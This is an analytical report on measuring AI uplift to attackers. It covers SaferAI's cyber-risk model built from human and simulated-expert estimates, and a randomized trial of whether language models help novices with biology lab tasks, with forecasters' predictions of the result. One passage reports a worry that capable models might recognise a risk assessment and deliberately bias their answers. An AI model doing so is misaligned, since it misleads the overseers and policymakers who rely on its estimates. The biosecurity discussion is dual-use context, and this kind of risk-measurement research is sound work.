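Each $p$ is the chance that the criminals complete one step, given that they completed the step before. For the ransomware attack, the experts estimated the effect of AI on six steps, from getting into the network to getting paid. Without AI, the chances were 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%. Their product is about 3.3%. SaferAI did not ask about steps that criminals complete at least 85% of the time anyway.

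Small changes to each step compound in this calculation. If AI made each of the six steps 10% more likely to succeed, so that a 60% chance became 66%, for example, the chance of completing all six would rise by 77%, to 5.8%. Similarly, an expert whose estimates are 10% too high for each step will overestimate the overall chance by 77%.

The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and SaferAI combined these using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen values. SaferAI first turned each range into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely the expert thought each value was. For each repetition, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values to get one possible figure for annual damage. The results formed a distribution showing the average damage and how uncertain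 it was.

Taking all the values in one repetition from the same expert affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks that AI will triple both the number of attacks and the damage from each, and another thinks that it will change neither. The first expert then expects total damage to grow ninefold and the second expects it to stay the same, so the average is a fivefold increase. If the computer mixed their answers, it would also produce threefold increases that neither expert predicted, and the average would fall to fourfold.

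Within one expert's answers, however, the computer draws each quantity separately, as if they were unrelated. This is unrealistic. If attacks became more profitable, for example, more criminals would probably attempt them. An expert who underestimates how much AI helps at one step may also do so at all the others, and the simulated range will then be too narrow. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the modellers defends this choice on the grounds that describing the links between quantities would require still more numbers from the experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this burden grows quickly, since ten quantities form 45 pairs.

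### Most of the attackers are not novices

SaferAI described the attackers with a five-level scale from RAND. Only the lowest level resembles a novice.

| Level | Attackers | Attacks in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Fraud with altered invoices |
| 2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft; selling stolen login details |
| 3 | About ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million | Disrupting online services; ransomware against smaller firms; ransomware against large firms |
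| 4 | Leading institutions with advanced cyber capabilities | Sabotage of smaller and larger electricity networks |
| 5 | The top cyber units of leading states | Espionage |

The nine human experts therefore estimated how much AI would help a team of about ten professionals. Some argued that AI could raise the average by helping the weaker teams at this level. Others replied that a group must already be skilled to reach this level. We can't infer much from either argument about someone with no training, who might gain more from AI because everything is new to them, or less because they fail at a step where the model can't help.

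Of the nine attacks, the amateur invoice fraud had the largest estimated uplift from 2025 models. The stated reasons were that AI could write convincing personal emails and gather information about the targets. But this estimate came entirely from simulated experts, which were language models told to answer as specialists. The estimated uplift also had no clear relationship to the attackers' skill across the nine attacks.

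### Where the human experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance of completing a step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imaginary models became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that part of the explanation is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If criminals already complete a step 80% of the time, even an expert who thinks AI will be extremely useful can raise that figure by a quarter at most. The number of attackers, by contrast, could double or grow tenfold.

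The quantities also depend on things that a test of hacking ability doesn't measure. Some experts said that technical skill wasn't the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware criminal. Larger criminal organisations supply the software and choose whom to work with, and one had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought that new groups could manage without these organisations. AI could also save criminals a lot of time, but it was unclear whether they would use that time to launch more attacks, because more attacks would attract more police attention.

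One of the experts' largest disagreements about probabilities was over whether the victim would pay. Many found it hard to infer this from a model's results on hacking puzzles. They said that abilities tended to improve together in earlier AI models, so a model that was good at programming was probably good at negotiating too, but that newer training methods had weakened this connection. The pilot's two groups were divided over the same kind of inference from a benchmark to a task, but here the benchmark has even less in common with the task.

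Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts with unusual opinions were less sure of them. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's mean. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, while others were about as confident as when they agreed. The correlation doesn't measure calibration, because the group's mean could be wrong and an expert who confidently disagreed with it could be right.

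Some experts gave odd answers. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was only a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. SaferAI had no measured results to check whether these were mistakes.

### Simulated experts compared with human ones

SaferAI needed thousands of estimates to cover nine attacks, with about ten quantities each, at several levels of AI ability. It couldn't recruit enough people to supply them, so it used simulated experts for the other eight attacks. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, including a specialist in network defence, an analyst of malicious software and an AI security researcher. The model analysed each benchmark task, made an estimate, checked it for overconfidence and gave a final answer. SaferAI ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved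 the estimates in early tests.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) argue for this approach in *Scalable Delphi*. They suggest that language models may have learned enough from training on a large amount of technical literature to give useful probabilities, especially when they are given the same evidence as human experts. The models are also cheap and fast enough to use for many more questions.

SaferAI tested the idea by having the simulated experts estimate the ransomware attack as well. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' predicted increase in total damage was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. A few low estimates can produce a difference this large because they are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put both the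 number of attackers and the number of attacks per group 70% below the human figures, the total number of attacks is 9% of what the humans expected (0.3 × 0.3).

The close agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because the humans and the language model received the same baselines. If the baseline for a step is 80% and the humans expect AI to help at all, their answer must be between 80% and 100%. A program that always repeated the baseline would be within 20 percentage points of that answer.

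The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which may reflect real agreement or just the fact that they were all the same model in different roles. Unlike the humans, they did not become more uncertain about more capable AI. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them that it could also solve all the easier tasks.

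In two of the other attacks, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 would reduce the damage. One reason they gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction was probably a by-product of narrower ranges. SaferAI calculated the mean of each quantity as

$$\frac{a + 4m + b}{6},$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the distribution. Suppose that the most likely number of attacks without AI is 50, but the number could be anything from 10 to 500. The mean is then about 118. If a simulated expert thinks that AI makes 55 attacks most likely, and gives a range of 30 to 80, the mean is 55. The expert expected slightly more attacks, but the calculation shows a fall of more than half.

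SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes an experiment that gives some evidence that a reviewer can catch errors. SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This doesn't establish that the other nine figures were right.

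In an earlier comparison, the simulated experts' estimates and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. Murray and colleagues found that the language model's answers were generally closer to those of the more cautious humans, partly because its reasoning included doubts that solving competition puzzles was of much use in real attacks. When human experts disagree, a model's agreement with one side doesn't show which side is right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers to make decisions.

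### Who should supply the estimates

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a workshop where 22 experts discussed open problems in this kind of modelling, including who should make the estimates. The participants considered subject specialists, professional forecasters and simulated experts.

They thought specialists gave the most valid estimates. But specialists are scarce, and even fewer also know enough about AI. Forecasters with a good record can do as well as specialists on some questions, but nobody yet knows whether they can on questions such as how much a particular AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack.

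Simulated experts are the easiest to obtain, but using them is partly circular, because an AI model is estimating the danger of AI models. If it underrates what models like itself can do, its risk estimates will be too low. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models might recognise that they are in a risk assessment and deliberately give biased answers. Policymakers may distrust the results even if they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend research on ways to combine simulated estimates with human oversight.

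The list leaves out people who have watched many beginners work with AI. They might have helped settle the pilot experts' disagreement about how much unskilled people can do alone and how well they use AI.

More data would help with these estimates, but records of past attacks rarely show what AI contributed. As more criminals use AI undetected, it will also become harder to find out how well they would have done without it. Controlled trials may then be the only way to get a baseline.

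Jackson and colleagues suggest using such trials to check separate parts of a risk model. Researchers could, for example, measure how novice hackers perform at one step with an AI model and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Neither of SaferAI's panels had such a measurement to compare its answers with.

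## Forecasts of a laboratory trial with beginners, and the result

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology, ran a randomized controlled trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people make predictions, asked 77 people to predict them. Most of the forecasters expected far too many novices to succeed, particularly among those with AI.

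### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the trial's main laboratory methods. They weren't typical members of the public, though, since 81% were undergraduates and half came from a biological field.

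Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, but the staff taught only safety. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do each task, and they could try as often as they liked.

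The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. They stand in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Someone who fails at any of these steps can't build a virus, so Active Site counted participants as successful only if they completed all three. Two other tasks, a warm-up in measuring liquids and a measurement of RNA, didn't count towards this result.

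All participants had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment, so the groups differed in access to AI but not in training. Active Site blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, for the internet group. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety filters, so the result is weak evidence of how a public product would perform if it refused some of the questions.

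Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. After the sessions ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who was in which group, Active Site also lowered the standard for success at producing the virus. This change could not have reduced the success rates, so it doesn't explain why they were below the forecasts.

### The result

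Five of the 76 participants with the internet alone completed all three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time, so the main result provides no evidence of uplift.

The table compares the success rates with the figures Active Site had used to plan the trial. The rates for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

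| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Planned, internet alone | Planned, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | | |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 53% | 58% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | | |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

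The organisers had run pilot tests and consulted experts. Their estimate for growing cells without AI was nearly right, but their estimates for the other two core tasks were more than three times the actual results.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where participants with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These comparisons provide less evidence than 22 independent ones would, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

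Since only nine people completed all three core tasks, luck had a large influence on the main result. With one more success in the AI group, the ratio would have been 0.99, and with two more, 1.18. Active Site also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so a gain in growing cells counts as some evidence of a gain elsewhere. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. For the core tasks, it gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. For a typical task of this kind, whether or not it was in the trial, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

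These pooled estimates use much more of the data than the count of four against five, but they depend on the assumption that AI's effects on the tasks are related. Hong and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial can't establish that there is one.

### What the forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of the novices in each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The last two columns of the table show the uplift that the forecasts imply.

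| Forecasters | Median without AI | Median with AI | Gain in points | Ratio of the medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| 47 experts of both kinds | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| **Trial result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** | **0.79** |

The medians for the biosecurity experts alone were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every median in the table is too high, but the superforecasters' 8% for novices without AI was less than two percentage points above the result.

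### Which forecasts the result rules out

A forecast can miss because the forecaster was wrong or because the participants happened to do unusually badly. A confidence interval shows how much of the miss could be chance. Hong and colleagues use Wilson's method for success rates, which works better than the simplest formula when there are few successes. If a share $p$ of $n$ people succeed, the limits are

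$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For four successes among 77 people, this gives 7.3% plus or minus 5.3 points, or a range from 2.0% to 12.6%.

All the median forecasts for novices with AI are above that range. If the true success rate were 27%, as the whole panel's median implies, only about one trial in a million would have four or fewer successes among the 77. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, only about one in 280 would.

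Dropouts don't account for the forecasting error, although forecasts that didn't allow for them would have been a little too high. Among the 64 people in the AI group who attended nearly every session, the same four successes give a rate of 6.3%, with an interval from 2.5% to 15.0%, which is still below 16%.

The forecasts for novices without AI were more accurate. Five of 76 people succeeded, which gives a confidence interval of 2.8% to 14.5% for the true success rate. This includes the superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the whole panel's 12%, but not the experts' overall forecast of 20% or the virologists' 30%. If the true rate were 12%, five or fewer people would succeed about 9% of the time, so the gap between the panel's forecast and the result may be due to chance.

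The trial contradicts the forecasts of uplift if uplift is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured as a ratio. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, and every gain in the table is larger than 6.9. The ratio between the groups was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes every ratio in the table, so the trial doesn't rule out the doubling that the medians imply.

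The two results are compatible because a doubling adds fewer percentage points when the baseline is low. Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 4% to 8%. There would be about a 19% chance that five or more of the 76 people without AI succeeded, and about a 25% chance that four or fewer of the 77 people with AI did. The chance of both would be only about 5%. These results make a doubling from 4% to 8% possible but unlikely, and they rule out a doubling from 20% to 40%.

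The trial was also too small to detect moderate uplift at such low success rates. Active Site had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect it expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the baseline success rate the trial found, the chance was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if AI tripled them. The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

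### Errors about beginners and errors about AI

A forecast of the success rate with AI combines a belief about how well beginners do unaided with a belief about how much AI helps them. The error can be split in the same way. The whole panel's 27% was 5.2 times the actual rate, and

$$\frac{27}{5.2} = \frac{12}{6.6} \times \frac{27/12}{5.2/6.6} \approx 1.8 \times 2.8.$$

The panel's baseline was 1.8 times the trial's, and its uplift ratio was 2.8 times the trial's. The same calculation gives quite different proportions for the superforecasters and virologists.

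| Forecasters | Overestimate of success with AI | Due to the baseline | Due to uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 5.2 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Superforecasters | 3.1 times | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Virologists | 7.7 times | 4.6 times | 1.7 times |

By this measure, the superforecasters were nearly right about beginners but overestimated how much AI would help, while the virologists' error was mostly about beginners. However, the last column uses the trial's uncertain ratio of 0.79. If the pooled estimate of 1.32 is closer to the truth, the errors about uplift shrink to a factor of 1.7 for the whole panel, 1.5 for the superforecasters and almost nothing for the virologists.

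The virologists' ratio of 1.33 is the closest in the survey to the pooled estimates of 1.32 and 1.42, although their predicted success rates were the furthest off. Their low ratio may be a by-product of their high baseline, so it doesn't show that they understood how much AI helps. Someone who thinks that 30% of novices would succeed unaided can't predict a ratio above 3.3, and even a doubling requires a success rate of 60%. The virologists also predicted a larger gain in percentage points than the superforecasters did, 10 compared with 8.

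The ratio of two medians can also differ from the ratio that a typical forecaster had in mind. Suppose that three virologists predicted these success rates:

- 5% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 8
- 30% without AI and 35% with it, a ratio of 1.2
- 40% without AI and 80% with it, a ratio of 2

The median without AI is 30% and the median with AI is 40%, as in the survey, so the ratio of the medians is 1.33. But the median of the three ratios is 2. None of the three people expected a ratio of 1.33, because the two medians come from different people. The same could be true of the real virologists. When Parry and colleagues combined them with the biosecurity experts, the ratio of the medians was 2.0, the same as for the superforecasters.

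Some evidence from the trial suggests that people without AI overrate it. Hong and colleagues asked participants in the second and eighth weeks how much AI helped, or would have helped, with the tasks. Participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced. Both groups worked on the same tasks and reported similar effort and frustration. The forecasters in the survey were more like the group without AI, because they had to imagine how much AI would help a beginner in this laboratory.

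The trial should at least make the baseline easier to estimate in future. METR, which evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, reports that experts had disagreed strongly about what novices could do (METR, 2026). Organisers can now tell a panel that 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI in one trial. They should also give the interval of 2.8% to 14.5%, because its upper end is about five times its lower end and SaferAI's pilot showed that experts tend to build on whatever baseline they are given.

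### Superforecasters compared with experts

Knowledge of laboratory work didn't help people predict this result. The medians of virologists, who know the work best, were the furthest from the truth, and those of superforecasters, most of whom have presumably never done such work, were the closest. The differences between the groups are uncertain, however, so it would be rash for organisers to replace experts with forecasters on this basis.

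Parry and colleagues tested the differences in two ways, starting with t-tests, which check whether the means of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. None of the results met the usual 5% standard. The closest came from comparing virologists' forecasts for novices with AI to everyone else's, where a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. For novices without AI, that probability was 18%.

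Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave even weaker evidence of a difference, with p-values of 24% for novices with AI and 73% for novices without it. A t-test compares means, so a few very high answers from superforecasters could explain the 73% despite medians of 8% and 20%. They could bring the means together even if most superforecasters answered far lower than the experts.

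The second test was a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the survey with other people. It draws new groups at random from the existing answers, so that some answers appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the medians. In more than 75% of these simulated surveys, the superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, although it did not hold in the remaining simulations.

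Somewhat stronger evidence comes from the 15 people whose forecasts scored best over 12 questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, there would be about a 1.5% chance of the top 15 including no virologists. This figure slightly overstates the evidence that the groups differ, because Parry and colleagues chose the cut-off of 15 after trying others.

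More respondents would have made the comparison between the groups more precise, but it would still have rested on a single trial. Most people guessed too high, so anyone who tends to give low answers had an advantage. If 35% of the novices had succeeded both with and without AI, the virologists would have looked like much better forecasters than the superforecasters. Superforecasters may well be better at this kind of question, perhaps because they are used to asking how often difficult projects succeed. To distinguish that skill from a tendency to give low answers, researchers would need several trials, including some in which beginners did surprisingly well.

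When choosing a panel now, it is probably safest not to rely on virologists alone. In this survey, the overall median forecast for novices with AI was 27%, but it would have been 16% with only the superforecasters and 40% with only the experts. This 24-point gap is far larger than the difference the trial found between having AI and not having it.

### Forecasts of a repeat

The Forecasting Research Institute told the forecasters the trial's result and what the others had predicted, then sent them a second survey three months after the first. Of the original 77, 65 replied. One question was how many novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with newer models.

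Most forecasters lowered their earlier estimates. Their new median was 7% for a 2026 repeat of the trial, with the middle half of answers between 6% and 7.5%, and 11% for 2030, with the middle half between 8% and 15%. Both medians were below the 27% the panel had originally predicted for 2025.

The range of 6% to 7.5% for 2026 shows how closely the forecasters' best guesses agreed, not how uncertain each forecaster was. The result of a repeat could easily fall outside that range. With 77 people in the AI group, only a result of exactly five successes would fall within it, and even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, that would happen only about 18% of the time. The number of successes could easily be anything from two to ten. The forecasters had also seen one another's earlier answers, so some may have moved towards the group as well as towards the measured result.

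AI models have changed quickly, so there is less reason for forecasts to stay close to the trial's measured result. METR notes that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with AI and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held people back. They conclude that trials with newer models could find greater uplift. This gives some reason to think that 7% is too low, although the evidence concerns the quality of the models' advice, which a beginner still has to carry out.

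Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as something for the future. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the work, and METR proposes running such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full attention, although METR expects later ones to be quicker because the organisers have learned how to run them.

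A repeat of the same size would be too small to show whether the forecast for 2026 or the one for 2030 was closer to the truth. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 7% in one trial from 11% in another would take about 800 people with AI in each. A repeat of the original size could still easily detect a much larger change. If newer models raised the success rate to the 40% that the experts had expected in 2025, about 31 of 77 people would succeed instead of four.

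## Why the laboratory forecasts were too high

A forecaster predicting how many of Active Site's novices would succeed with AI had to judge whether the models knew enough, whether novices would get that knowledge out of them, whether novices would notice wrong advice, and whether novices had the manual skill to carry out good advice. Being a little too optimistic about each produces a large error in the forecast. If each goes right 70% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of novices will succeed, but a forecaster who puts each chance at 90% will predict 66%.

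Most of the evidence in 2025 concerned the models' knowledge, which was impressive. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outscored 94% of virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities, according to METR. Such results help explain why the forecasters' median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, when only 5.2% did.

### Novices with AI on written and coding tasks

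Beginners with AI also do well on tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most did a single long task, either with or without AI.

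Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It is close to the ratio of the accuracies only because accuracy was low.

The study probably appeared too late for the forecasters to use, but it shows what they could reasonably have extrapolated from written tasks. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise the laboratory trial's 6.6% success rate without AI to 23%, close to the forecasters' 27%.

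Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices with the internet alone. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices with the internet alone. Experts did better on a molecular biology test, scoring 32.5%, compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate what they know.

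The models usually scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, they scored 49.2% alone, nearly twice as much as novices using them. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from that exam posted online, so this is weak evidence that the novices added anything.

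AI gave novices no measurable advantage on one long virology task, where they scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret. If their suspicion is right, uplift depends a lot on how much people can easily find without AI.

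### Why the laboratory was different

Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the models are unlikely to explain the difference in results. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory trial ran without safety filters and about 90% of the participants with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

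In a written test, an expert has already decided what the problem is, described it in technical terms and included the facts that matter. A novice can paste the question into a model and succeed by submitting its answer. In the laboratory, the novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them, then act on the reply. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overestimate how useful models are to novices partly because an expert who asks a model for help can phrase the question well and reject a bad answer.

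There are three main explanations for what went wrong after that: the participants lacked hands-on skill, they used the models badly, or the models gave them wrong advice. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different forecasts for newer models.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard or impossible to put into words, such as a feel for whether cells look healthy. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times under supervision. If laboratory work depends mainly on this kind of knowledge, a model that communicates in text can't help a beginner much.

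In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a historical case for this view. A Soviet weapons facility took five years to reproduce another institute's work, despite having extensive written instructions and samples. It needed a visit from the original scientists, then three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and that non-experts can't tell when a model's instructions contain a serious error.

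Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that tacit knowledge is a reliable barrier. As *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they think analysts can break it down into separate abilities, and that models can put much of what each ability requires into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself demanding technical work largely from online sources, solving unexpected problems along the way. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

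Neither historical example helps a forecaster much in estimating a percentage. Breivik is known because he succeeded, so his case doesn't show how many people with similar training would fail. The Soviet facility also eventually succeeded, but its task was much larger than anything in the trial, and its staff had no AI.

The trial's results are more relevant, and they don't fit a simple version of either view. Growing human cells requires sterile technique and judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of participants with only the internet managed it, as did 69% of those with AI. Evidently many beginners can learn at least some tacit skills in eight weeks without a teacher.

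Participants may have learned the hands-on skills mainly by watching videos. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold or move something, so know-how that is hard to write down may still be easy to find online. This would also limit the uplift from AI, because both groups had access to the same videos.

The trial tested only part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up equipment or organise a team. Their success at growing cells doesn't show that they could have done any of those things.

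### How participants used the models

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. But their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

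Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used the models and their success at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes for the analysis. One might expect more use to go with more success if poor use was the problem. An increase of one standard deviation in use went with odds of success 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. For uploaded images, the figure was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52.

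This is weak evidence against the explanation. The interval for total use is wide enough to include a large benefit. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit. The number of tokens doesn't measure how well someone uses a model, since one precise question with a photograph may help more than many vague ones.

Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted participants' success at growing cells, but earlier experience with AI models or in biology didn't. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success. A forecaster would therefore have benefited from knowing how well the participants reasoned, which the word "novice" doesn't convey.

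The written tasks are better evidence that people use models badly. When a model scores 49.2% alone and novices who can consult it score 25.3%, the novices are somehow missing correct answers that the model can give. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps when the model is right more often than the user, but a beginner can't easily tell when that is the case.

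### Wrong advice on one task

In the laboratory, deferring to the model could be a mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out where people failed at assembling DNA. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a suitable method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have been an ideal problem for a language model.

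The original analysis overstated how many people with AI had chosen the right materials, because it judged them by what they requested. Of the 60 people who requested materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

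| Stage | Participants with AI | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Thirty-one people failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, and 17 failed after choosing correctly. Twelve people succeeded at the manual work, which is 21% of the 56 people in the original count and 41% of the 29 in the new one.

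Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate for the manual work "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with the right choices. Those 31 people may have been less careful or less able in general, and so more likely to fail at the manual work too. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on 29 people, which gives a 95% interval from 26% to 59% by Wilson's method.

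Even if the 41% figure is right, wrong choices explain only part of the forecasting error. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group. That is twice the actual 16%, but far below the 85.5% that the organisers used to plan the trial.

The conversations show that the models made serious mistakes. The notebooks alone can't prove this, because a participant who made a wrong choice might have ignored good advice or left out information the model needed. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for this task. Participants with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

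Beginners were poorly equipped to catch these mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of the novices with AI tried to check what the models told them. Yet when novices with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. For novices without AI, the figure was about 35%. In a laboratory, a failed attempt shows that something is wrong, but a beginner can't easily tell whether the cause was the advice or their own technique. They may repeat the manual work more carefully with materials that could never have worked.

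### Which errors each explanation can account for

Poor use of the models and wrong advice from them may explain why the forecasters overestimated uplift. But these problems affect only people who have AI, so they don't explain why the virologists expected far too many novices to succeed without it.

Beginners' lack of manual skill is an obvious explanation for that error, but the reanalysis suggests that they also had trouble choosing the right materials. Even with AI's help, nearly half of the people who requested materials went on to use the wrong ones. The internet group faced the same choice and had a similar success rate on the whole task, 18%, so many of them may have made the same mistake. Choosing materials may seem routine to a virologist, so this would be another case of experts knowing the steps of a task but misjudging how hard each one is for beginners.

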